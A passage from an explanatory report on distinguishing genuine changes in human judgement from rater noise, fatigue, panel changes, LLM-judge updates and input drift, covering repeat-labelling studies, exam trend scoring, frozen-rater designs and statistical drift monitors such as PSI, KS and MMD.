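The kidney researchers then split participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Fitted models | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | Stable | Stable | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| C2 | 49 | Stable | Unstable | The same, but started with more features |
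| C3 | 55 | Unstable | Stable | Used many features throughout |
| C4 | 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

A median split labels about half of the participants unstable no matter how consistent they are, so the group sizes do not show how common instability is. The choices also do not show why people changed. Participants in C1 and C2 may have narrowed their attention because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them, and whether a model should follow them depends on the reason.

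People with unstable answers were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its average error rate was 0.16 higher in C4 than in C1. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers, pooled. It made more errors than the small network in every group, and its error rate was 0.05 higher in C4 than in C1. Some difference between the groups was inevitable, because if a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

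If the noise were steady, the error rate would stay level after training, but it rose. When the researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones, errors in C4 increased significantly after training on session 1, 3 or 4, and not quite significantly after session 2 (p = 0.06). The increase was small. For training on the first session, their regression implies that C4's error rate rose from about 27% at the tenth later comparison to 31% at the 240th, and C1's from about 15% to 17%, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms. Either people's choices were shifting systematically or they were answering less carefully as the study went on.

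The instability arose within days, whatever its cause. Participants who completed all five sessions took about 201 hours, or a little over eight days, and the whole study spanned about two weeks. The results are therefore useful for estimating a noise floor, but they don't show how judgements change over years. The participants were also lay people deciding hypothetical cases, and transplant doctors with real patients might be more or less consistent. Each repeated comparison appeared twice per session, but the researchers did not report changes within a session separately from changes between sessions, so it is unclear how much of the instability arises within a 22-minute session.

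### How often people repeat their own labels

Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study gave the same answer about 99% of the time on three uncontroversial kidney comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Misclicks probably don't explain the difference, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one.

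Self-agreement in ordinary labelling work can be lower still. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label the same items again after two weeks. The workers matched their own first label 74.2% of the time, ranging from 69.2% for judging the sentiment of a text to 80.5% for deciding whether a word such as "it" refers to anything. Individual rates ran only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people. But the researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these figures apply to hard items rather than a typical dataset.

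There is less evidence on comparisons between chatbot responses, which reward models learn from. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 such comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, that difference could be due to chance, although it is in the direction the kidney results suggest.

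Measured consistency also depends on what counts as a change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. This does not by itself show greater stability than in other studies, because most of them would count a one-point move, such as from "slightly similar" to "neither", as a changed label.

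A change of format adds disagreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students rated chatbot responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same responses in pairs. The preferences implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choices only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counted as a match for anything. Some of the mismatch is ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated from the effect of format because no student repeated the same format.

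### Fatigue and the rater's state

Raters can also become less accurate during a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reanalysed human labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles. They found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They picked these nine for their decline, so the finding doesn't show how common such declines are. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning.

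Labels can deteriorate from batch to batch over a longer project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and two of them gave increasingly long runs of the same label, as if labelling automatically. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on tweets labelled more than a day apart. The students spread the later batches over more days, partly because of coursework deadlines, so the data cannot separate the effect of fatigue from that of the time gap. These figures compare different people, so they do not give a noise floor for any one rater, but they suggest that labels from the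 end of a project may be noisier than those from the start.

When raters work in different states, a reward model learns an average of their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic. Suppose raters choose response a over response b with probability p₀ in their normal state and p₀ + δ under strain, and a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain. The share of choices for a in the training data is then

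(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ = 0.50, δ = 0.15 and f = 0.20, this share rises from 0.50 to 0.53. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap then rises from 0 to log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. The 0.12 increase multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing a instead of b by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. When λ = 0.1, this factor is about 3.3.

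If strain pushes raters in the same direction, the share stays at 0.53 however many labels the developer buys, because only random effects average out over many labels. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or 48, independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the effect as a hypothesis to test, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

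A mismatch between the two rounds of annotation could make annotation drift look like a changed standard, for example if fresh raters gave the old labels and exhausted raters give the new ones.

### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose a rater has a usual answer to each yes-or-no item and departs from it with probability p, independently each time. Two labels differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which has probability

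p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.10, this is 18%, so raters who give their usual answer nine times in ten will seem to have changed their minds about almost a fifth of the items. The kidney study's instability figures are estimates of p, not of this disagreement rate. If everyone were equally inconsistent, instability of 6% to 20% would mean that 11% to 32% of labels change on repetition.

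Majority votes reduce the amount of disagreement to expect without drift. If each of three raters independently departs from the usual answer with probability p, their majority vote departs from it with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 0.028 when p = 0.10. Two such votes differ with probability 2 × 0.028 × 0.972, or about 5%.

Both results assume that departures are independent and equally likely on every item, and the second also assumes that the raters share a usual answer. Ambiguous items break these assumptions because departures cluster on them. Suppose 64 items in 100 are so clear that nobody changes their answer, and the other 36 are answered by coin toss. Single labels differ on half of the 36, which again gives 18%. But the majority of three coin tosses is itself a coin toss, so majority votes also differ on 18% of the items instead of 5%.

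Real labels fall between these extremes. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 bilingual raters marked 96 short texts as hateful or not, then repeated the task two to eight weeks later. On average, raters matched their own label 74.5% of the time, which corresponds to p = 0.15 in the simple formula. If the assumptions held, the majority votes of 22 such raters would differ on fewer than one text in a thousand, but they differed on 11.6%. Any two raters agreed on only 64.2% of the texts, so many votes were probably close enough for a few changed answers to change the result.

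### Comparing new labels with the floor

To estimate the noise floor, a developer can have raters label a random sample again within days, hiding the repeats among new items. The gap has to be long enough for raters to forget their answers but short enough that knowledge and norms stay the same. There is no agreed interval. The review in *Consistency is Key* describes a word-matching task in which self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month, but the hate-speech raters showed no clear decline between two and eight weeks. Both rounds should use the same interface and similar shift lengths.

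If the original raters are no longer available, their noise can't be measured this way, and today's raters may be more or less consistent. If the two groups have different departure rates, p₁ and p₂, the floor is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, which is 22% for rates of 0.15 and 0.10.

The developer then needs a separate floor for each level of difficulty. Expert opinion is a poor way to sort the items. In *Consistency is Key*, two researchers labelled items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Splits in the original votes or raters' reported strength of preference are better guides, provided the format stays the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared two formats and found little overlap between the items that caused strong disagreement in each.

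Suppose raters label 200 clear items and 200 close ones twice within a week, and change 4% of the clear labels and 35% of the close ones. Three years later, raters relabel 700 old clear items and 300 old close ones, and change 9% of the clear labels and 37% of the close ones. The 5-point rise for clear items is more than sampling error would explain (95% confidence interval about 2 to 8 points). The interval for the 2-point rise for close items, −7 to 11 points, is too wide to show whether their rate changed. A developer who pooled the items would have missed the rise for clear items, because the overall rate fell from 19.5% to 17.4% as the share of clear items grew from 50% to 70%.

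The direction of the changes also helps distinguish drift from noise, as in Smith's rereadings of prostate biopsies, because noise alone should move about as many labels one way as the other. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of phrasing that readers find annoying, had two annotators each relabel 80 hidden repeats. They kept their original labels on 61 and 67 items, respectively. The first annotator moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it, and the second moved two in and none out. This check needs a random sample, because if the developer relabels only items originally marked annoying, noise can only move items out of that category.

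Subtracting the floor slightly understates how many items have a new usual answer, because a reversed item can still receive its old label by chance. If D is the share of yes-or-no labels that changed and F is the floor, and raters are equally noisy in both rounds, the share of items whose usual answer has reversed is

(D − F) / (1 − 2F)

For the clear items, this is 0.05 / 0.92, or 5.4%. As F approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero, and relabelling an item cannot show whether the standard for it has changed.

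## Telling a changed standard from changed inputs, annotators or instruments

Suppose an assistant's answers matched raters' choices 84% of the time last year and 77% this year, and the fall is larger than the noise floor. The cause could be input drift (users sending harder questions), annotation drift (new staff at the labelling company) or judgement drift. If an LLM judge produced the scores, an update to the judge could also explain the fall.

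All four explanations predict the same seven-point fall, so researchers cannot distinguish them from the two percentages alone. They can separate the causes by holding the items, the scorer, the labels or some of the raters fixed while the rest changes. This rules out whatever they held fixed as a cause of the change, leaving everything that varied as a possible cause.

### Rescoring old exam answers

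Testing agencies have faced this problem for decades. When the average score on a written question falls, either the pupils did worse or the scorers became stricter. To find out which, an agency has its current scorers also mark some answers from the previous round, a practice called trend scoring. The old answers haven't changed, so a systematic difference from their original scores must come from the scoring.

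The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils in fourth and eighth grade every four years, and some questions are repeated from one round to the next. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how the repeated questions are scored. The scoring guide for each one must stay the same. In each country, current scorers mark 200 old answers to each repeated question, and everyone who scores these questions has to take part. An online system distributes the old answers during the main scoring, so scorers mark old and new answers in the same period and with the same software.

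TIMSS also has two scorers independently mark 200 answers to each question from the current round, which shows how often scorers disagree when no time has passed. Similarly, NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, expects agreement across years on its own tests to be about as high as the earlier agreement between two scorers. The expected level depends on the question: nearly 100% for a simple mathematics question, but 60% is acceptable for a six-point writing task. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports that exact agreement across rounds averaged 97% for fourth-grade mathematics.

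Agreement rates do not show whether scorers have become stricter or more lenient, so the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) also calculates a t statistic:

t = average of (new score − old score) / (standard deviation of those differences / √N)

Suppose scorers mark 200 old answers again, the average falls by 0.05 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then t = −0.05 / (0.4 / √200), or about −1.77. According to NAEP's technical note *t statistics*, scorers stop work if t falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. They usually discuss sample answers or repeat their training before they resume. The limit is sensitive, with a false-alarm rate of about 15% in large samples.

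When new scorers depart from the old standard, NAEP treats the standard as correct and brings the scorers back to it. A developer who measures the same shift among raters of chatbot answers might instead conclude that the old labels are out of date.

### Correcting for a shift in scoring

An agency can adjust the results after scoring is finished. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) studied a US licensing exam for educators with 80 multiple-choice questions and 7 written ones. Two versions of the exam, Forms A and B, were reused unchanged. For each form, the new batch included written answers from just over 500 earlier candidates, which scorers marked in the same way as the new answers.

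| Average total score | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier candidates, original scoring | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| The same candidates, rescored | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| New candidates | 83.8 | 82.9 |

On Form A, the new candidates appear to have done 1.4 points worse than the earlier ones. But the new scorers also marked the earlier candidates 0.9 points lower, so only 0.5 points of the fall reflects the candidates themselves. On Form B, more lenient scoring accounts for 0.8 points of an apparent 1.7-point gain. (Liao and colleagues put the two scoring shifts at −0.84 and +0.72 before rounding.) The multiple-choice section, which is scored with a fixed key, supports the corrected figures. On that section, new candidates scored 0.4 points lower on Form A and 0.6 points higher on Form B.

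Subtracting one number is only approximate, because scorers rarely become stricter or more lenient by the same amount at every level of answer quality. On Form A the new scorers were stricter with average answers, and on Form B they were more lenient with weak ones. Liao and colleagues therefore used equating, which matches each total under the new scoring to the total at the same percentile under the original scoring of the same candidates. They found that using one scorer per old answer gave nearly the same conversion as using two, with typical differences of 0.13 to 0.30 points, so rescoring can cost less than the original scoring did.

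The choice of which old answers to rescore can also produce a false shift. Agencies often rescore equal numbers of answers at each score level to include enough of the rare scores. But a high original score may partly reflect a generous scorer, so a second scorer will tend to mark the answer lower. Similarly, a low score may partly reflect a harsh scorer, so it tends to go up. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the same scorers can seem stricter, more lenient or unchanged, depending on which answers the agency picked. In their example, each rescored answer is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2. If 90 of 100 answers originally scored 2 and the rest scored 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5. If 80 of them originally scored 1 and the rest scored 2, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

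Donoghue and Sgammato's solution uses second scores given at the time of the original scoring. For example, for all answers that first received a 2, they compare the second scores from that time with those given by current scorers. Ordinary inconsistency affects both sets, so a difference between them points to a real shift. In their simulations, this method gave false alarms about 1% to 2% of the time, however they chose the answers. A developer can use it only if someone double-labelled a sample when the dataset was new.

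Trend scoring measures the gap between the original scorers and the current ones. It does not show whether anyone changed their mind, because different people may have scored the two rounds.

### One repeated idea in each round

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, kept both the raters and the item the same. They recruited 63 researchers, 21 of them faculty, from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher took part in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round they rated seven research ideas for overall quality, from 0 to 10, and on eight narrower scales such as originality and clarity. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, used as a control, was written by a human and based on a recent paper in the researcher's own field. The control was the same in both rounds, but the participants did not know an idea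 would be repeated.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether human feedback improves an AI system. For each researcher, a language model generated 100 ideas, and an LLM judge picked the six it scored highest. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the judge on the researchers' ratings. The judge then picked six from the same 100 ideas for the second round. If the calibration had worked, the researchers should have preferred the second selection.

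They did rate it higher, by 0.29 points on average. But they also raised their rating of the unchanged control, by 0.44 points. If the control's rise shows how much more generous the researchers had become, it has to come off the gain:

corrected gain = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

The published figure is −0.156 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain was temporary and that scientists' judgement drifts.

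The evidence for drift is weak, because the control's rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121). The researchers may not have become more generous. Each had only one control, and their individual ratings were so inconsistent that a change of less than about 4.4 points could be noise. The noise also affects the corrected gain, whose confidence interval includes improvements larger than the original 0.29 points. The study therefore gives better reason to doubt the gain than to believe there was drift. Without the control, a developer would have reported an improvement that the full data do not confirm.

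The AI ideas that appeared in both rounds give another reason to doubt a general drift. The two selections came from the same pool and shared on average 2.78 of the six AI ideas, which were in effect anchor items too. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain 0.12 (p = 0.703). If overlap was unrelated to the ratings, the averages imply that the repeated ideas changed by about (6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) / 2.78, or −0.03 points. A general rise in generosity of 0.44 points should have raised their ratings as well.

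Familiarity may have raised the control's rating, since people can warm to an idea they have seen before. If so, subtracting the control's rise would remove too much, because new ideas would not get the same benefit. Using several controls per person, some new in the second round, would help separate familiarity from a change in standard. The researchers seemed to keep the same priorities over the three weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight scales contributed to the overall rating and found no significant change between rounds.

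### A frozen rater for eight years of peer review

Often nobody judges the same item twice. Reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, see new papers every year. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, asked whether they still give higher scores to papers with elaborate vocabulary, now that language models can supply it in seconds. If the link between vocabulary and scores weakens, the reviewers or the papers may have changed.

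To separate a changed standard from changed papers, Zheng used a frozen rater, a fixed scoring model applied to items from every period. Its reviews came from a public dataset of 81,850 machine-written reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025. One family of language models wrote them all between February and April 2025, from a single prompt. If vocabulary affects these reviews' scores differently for papers from 2018 and 2025, the papers must be the reason. Zheng compared the machine reviews with 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 submissions.

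The vocabulary measure is the number of syllables in an abstract's long words (three syllables or more), excluding technical terms, divided by the abstract's length. For each year, Zheng estimated how strongly this measure predicted a paper's score, holding constant the abstract's length, technical jargon and variation in sentence length. A weight of 0.142 means that when vocabulary was one standard deviation more elaborate, the score was 0.142 standard deviations higher.

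| Year | Human reviewers' weight on elaborate vocabulary | Frozen rater's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 |

The human weight fell from +0.142 to −0.015, while the frozen rater's went from +0.080 to +0.082. Zheng's comparison is a difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics:

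change in human weight = effect of changed papers + change in reviewers' standard

change in frozen rater's weight = effect of changed papers

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the change in the reviewers' standard. From the first year to the last, that change is (−0.015 − 0.142) − (0.082 − 0.080) = −0.159.

These endpoints exaggerate the decline. The human weight was highest in 2018, when only 922 papers had human ratings, and it had dropped to +0.018 by 2020. Zheng's main estimate uses all eight years and shows the human weight falling by 0.010 a year relative to the frozen rater's (90% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.016). Over seven years that is 0.07, less than half the change between the endpoints.

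Human weights might have shrunk for some general reason, such as noisier reviewing. To check, Zheng ran the same analysis on 40 placebo lists of random, fairly common words. The estimates for these lists centred on −0.0005 a year, and none was as large as the estimate for elaborate vocabulary. Another 30 analyses, with the years shuffled at random, also produced no decline as large. Reviewers continued to favour papers with varied sentence lengths, and that weight did not change relative to the frozen rater's. But their weight on technical jargon fell almost as fast as their weight on elaborate vocabulary, so the decline was not confined to purely stylistic wording.

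The subtraction is exact only if changes in the papers shift both raters' weights by the same amount, but Zheng assumes only that they shift them in the same direction. The amounts may differ. Suppose that strong papers once tended to use more elaborate vocabulary. Reviewers who cared only about the research would then have given elaborate papers higher scores. Once weaker authors can get the same vocabulary from a chatbot, it no longer predicts higher scores, even though the reviewers' standard is unchanged. A frozen rater that responds to the wording itself would still reward it, so the subtraction would show a change in standard that never happened. The placebos do not rule this out, because chatbots had no comparable effect on random lists of common words.

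The timing is some evidence against this explanation. The human weight was already close to zero in the 2023 round, whose papers were written before the release of ChatGPT, and vocabulary became much more elaborate only in 2024. But the weight had been just as low in 2020 before it recovered, so one low year is weak evidence. From 2018 to 2021 alone, the weight fell by an estimated 0.013 a year. This estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant (p = 0.359), but it is no smaller than the estimate for the whole period, so the decline may have begun before chatbots were common.

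The frozen rater also cannot show whether individual reviewers changed. The dataset contains 935 submissions from 2018 and 11,667 from 2025, so most of the later reviewers had probably not reviewed in 2018. New reviewers with different tastes would produce the same result as old reviewers changing their minds.

Even a frozen rater must be given the same text that the human reviewers read. Zheng found that the public dataset held the latest version of each abstract, which was often not the version reviewers had read. In a sample, the share of abstracts that authors had revised rose from 12% in 2018 to 72% in 2021. Restoring the earlier versions made the human decline slightly steeper. But the frozen rater had still read the later versions of the full papers, so it and the reviewers did not judge exactly the same text.

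### Frozen human labels

A frozen rater has to stay the same throughout, but most LLM judges do not, because a provider may update or withdraw a model at any time. To detect such changes, a developer can reverse Zheng's design by keeping a set of human labels fixed and having each version of the judge score the labelled items.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which humans had already scored from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average score shifted by 19 to 133 points between the versions in each pair. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the pair with the largest shift, would have seen its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores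 removed this false decline.

Correlation with human scores would have been a poor way to detect these shifts. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, even though the harshest model marked the same essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Comparing the old and new versions' marks on the same essays was more sensitive. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift needed about 100. For continuous monitoring, a developer can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence for a change that can be checked at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

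Comparing an LLM judge with a fixed set of old human labels can detect a change in the judge, but not a change in people's standard. If that standard has changed, a new judge that follows it will agree less with the old labels.

### Overlapping panels

When a labelling team changes, old and new raters need to work on some of the same material. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) examined an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. In the batches A and B shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

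Without an adjustment for reviewers, the agent's average score barely changed, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. With the adjustment it rose by 0.102 a month. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, gave 0.124. The arithmetic behind the difference is:

change in average score = change in the agent + sum of (change in each reviewer's share × that reviewer's severity)

Between 9 May and 10 August, B's share rose from zero to about 43%. That lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34, and hid most of an improvement of 0.48. If A had left on the day B arrived, nobody could have distinguished B's severity from a decline in the agent.

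The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity is constant, which was only roughly true. B scored lower than A in all nine batches they shared, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap also varied by criterion. B was much stricter about delays in the agent's replies but hardly differed from A on whether the video froze, so a correction for the overall score would be wrong for many individual criteria. If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the agent would have seemed to improve. Zhang and Esposito cannot distinguish that from real improvement, because the reviewers never rescored any old recordings.

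A developer looking for judgement drift can combine an overlapping panel with repeated items. Suppose five raters labelled 1,000 comments in 2022 and called 30% of them toxic. In 2026 the same five relabel the comments and call 36% toxic, while a new panel calls 45% toxic. Of the 15-point rise, 6 points come from people who changed their own labels and 9 from the difference between the panels. If the developer hired the new panel from a cheaper labour market, the 9 points are annotation drift. If the new panel better represents the people whose judgement counts today, they may be judgement drift. The successive relabellings of Civil Comments used different raters each time, so nobody can split the changes this way.

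### Comparing the designs

Each design leaves some causes unresolved, but a developer can combine designs. For example, hiding old items in every new batch and keeping a few long-serving raters on each panel would help show whether judgements changed because raters changed their minds or because different people were rating.

| Design | What stays fixed | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
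|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items with current raters | The items | A shift between the original labels and today's | Whether people changed their minds or different people did the labelling, unless the original raters return |
| Frozen rater | The scoring model | A change in human scores beyond what changed items explain, if changes in the items affect the model and people equally | Whether the same people changed or new people replaced them |
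| Frozen human labels | The items and their labels | A changed LLM judge | Changed people |
| Overlapping old and new panels | Some of the raters | A difference in severity between old and new raters | A shift that both panels share, unless they also label old items again |

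## Warning signs that need no new labels

Rescoring old items takes raters' time, so few developers could do it every week for every topic. A running system produces signals that need no new labels, such as the questions users send, the scores the model gives and the answers users reject. A developer can watch these all the time and collect new labels only when one of them changes.

### Comparing a recent window with a reference window

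An input monitor compares a recent window of data, such as the last two weeks, with a reference window, usually the training data or a period when the model worked well. It can compare the items themselves or the scores that a fixed model gives them, and neither comparison requires labels.

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's applicants resemble the people whose records trained a credit model. It sorts the data into groups and compares each group's share in the two windows:

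PSI = sum over groups of (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share / reference share)

Suppose a moderation model scores comments for toxicity, and the developer sorts them into three groups.

| Toxicity score | Reference share | Recent share | Difference | ln(recent / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.0182 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
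| High | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.693 | 0.0693 |

The products add up to a PSI of 0.0875. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is a very slight change and one above 0.2 is significant. The monitor raises no alert under that rule, although the share of comments with a high score has doubled.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that such cut-offs are hard to justify statistically. One problem is that they ignore sample size. With ten groups and a very large reference window, 100 recent items would give an average PSI of about 9/100, or 0.09, through sampling error alone. Watching only the model's average score is no safer. As du Pisanie and colleagues note, two features of the applicants can shift in ways that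 cancel out and leave the average where it was.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. For every possible score x, it finds the share of each window at or below x, written F(x), and takes the largest gap:

D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the example, 60% of the reference comments and 50% of the recent ones have a low score. If that is the largest gap, the KS statistic D is 0.10. With 1,000 comments in each window, the KS test raises an alarm, because any gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. With 200 in each, the threshold is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.10 doesn't raise an alarm. With a million in each, a gap of 0.002 is enough. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered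 in practice.

The KS test handles one number at a time, but software usually represents an image or a chatbot's response as a list of hundreds of numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares such lists through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the recent window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

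If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.14. When both windows come from the same distribution, items resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own, so MMD² is close to zero. To test whether 0.14 could be due to chance, the monitor shuffles the items between the windows many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least 0.14. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends MMD for high-dimensional data but notes that it needs an appropriate kernel.

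### Input alarms in hospitals

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, proposed that hospitals use input monitors to decide when to pay for new labels. They tested how well three such monitors detect change, using a classifier for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. One monitor compressed each image to 512 numbers, another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of data differ.

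The arrival of COVID-19 served as a natural experiment. The researchers compared samples of 500 X-rays from different months. The classifier's overall accuracy barely changed, but the combined monitor detected the first wave after some delay.

The researchers also artificially replaced part of a 4,000-image sample with images of one kind of patient. The combined monitor raised an alarm when images of patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. For extra male patients it took 40%, and with samples of 500 the monitor never detected them. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

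Kore and colleagues did not test whether waiting for an alarm saves money on labels or catches more errors. In the COVID-19 experiment, a hospital that bought labels after the alarm would have found almost no fall in overall accuracy. That would have been useful to know, but the hospital would not have caught a failing model.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the trigger itself. Its model predicted which patients would die within two weeks, using records of 143,049 people in seven Toronto hospitals. In a simulated deployment from March 2019 to August 2020, retraining when an MMD monitor raised an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. But whether a patient has died doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so this result supports input alarms only as a response to input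 drift.

Many alarms in everyday use have mundane causes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which patients need palliative care. Staff used a KS test to compare the last two weeks of scores with those on the training data, and checked each input separately. Most of the errors they found were technical, such as a database that was unavailable overnight. One input, the troponin blood test, seemed to be getting rarer because the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for it. By contrast, Subasri and colleagues' monitor detected no shift when two Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

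### Why input monitors cannot see a change in judgement alone

If the correct labels change but the distribution of items stays the same, no input monitor can detect the change, because input monitors track only the items.

1. A fixed model turns each item into an output by the same calculation in both years. Since the items have the same distribution, so do the outputs.
2. The monitor calculates a statistic, T, from the items and outputs. It uses the same calculation each year, so T also has the same distribution in both years.
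3. The monitor raises an alarm when T is above some limit, c. The probability of that is therefore the same in both years.
4. In a year when nothing has changed, this probability is the false-alarm rate, α.

P(alarm, labels changed) = P(T > c) = P(alarm, nothing changed) = α

If α is 5%, the monitor still has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm when every correct label has reversed. A larger sample or a better statistic does not help. A second fixed model, such as an LLM judge that nobody has updated, does not help either, because its outputs also depend only on the items.

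In Solozobov's test on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018, reversing up to 25% of the recorded repayment outcomes did not change any of four monitoring measures. Solozobov presents this as a check on the software, since the measures never use the outcomes. The measures can also stay over their limits for years, which doesn't help a developer decide when to relabel. Before Solozobov altered any outcomes, the population stability index for applicants' features was above 0.50 in every year from 2009, and all four measures were over their limits from 2012 onwards. The model dated from 2008, and borrowers had changed.

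Monitors that track only a summary score can miss even large changes in the items. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, selected images of handwritten letters so that their scores matched those of handwritten digits. An e-process based on those scores could not detect that letters had replaced all the digits.

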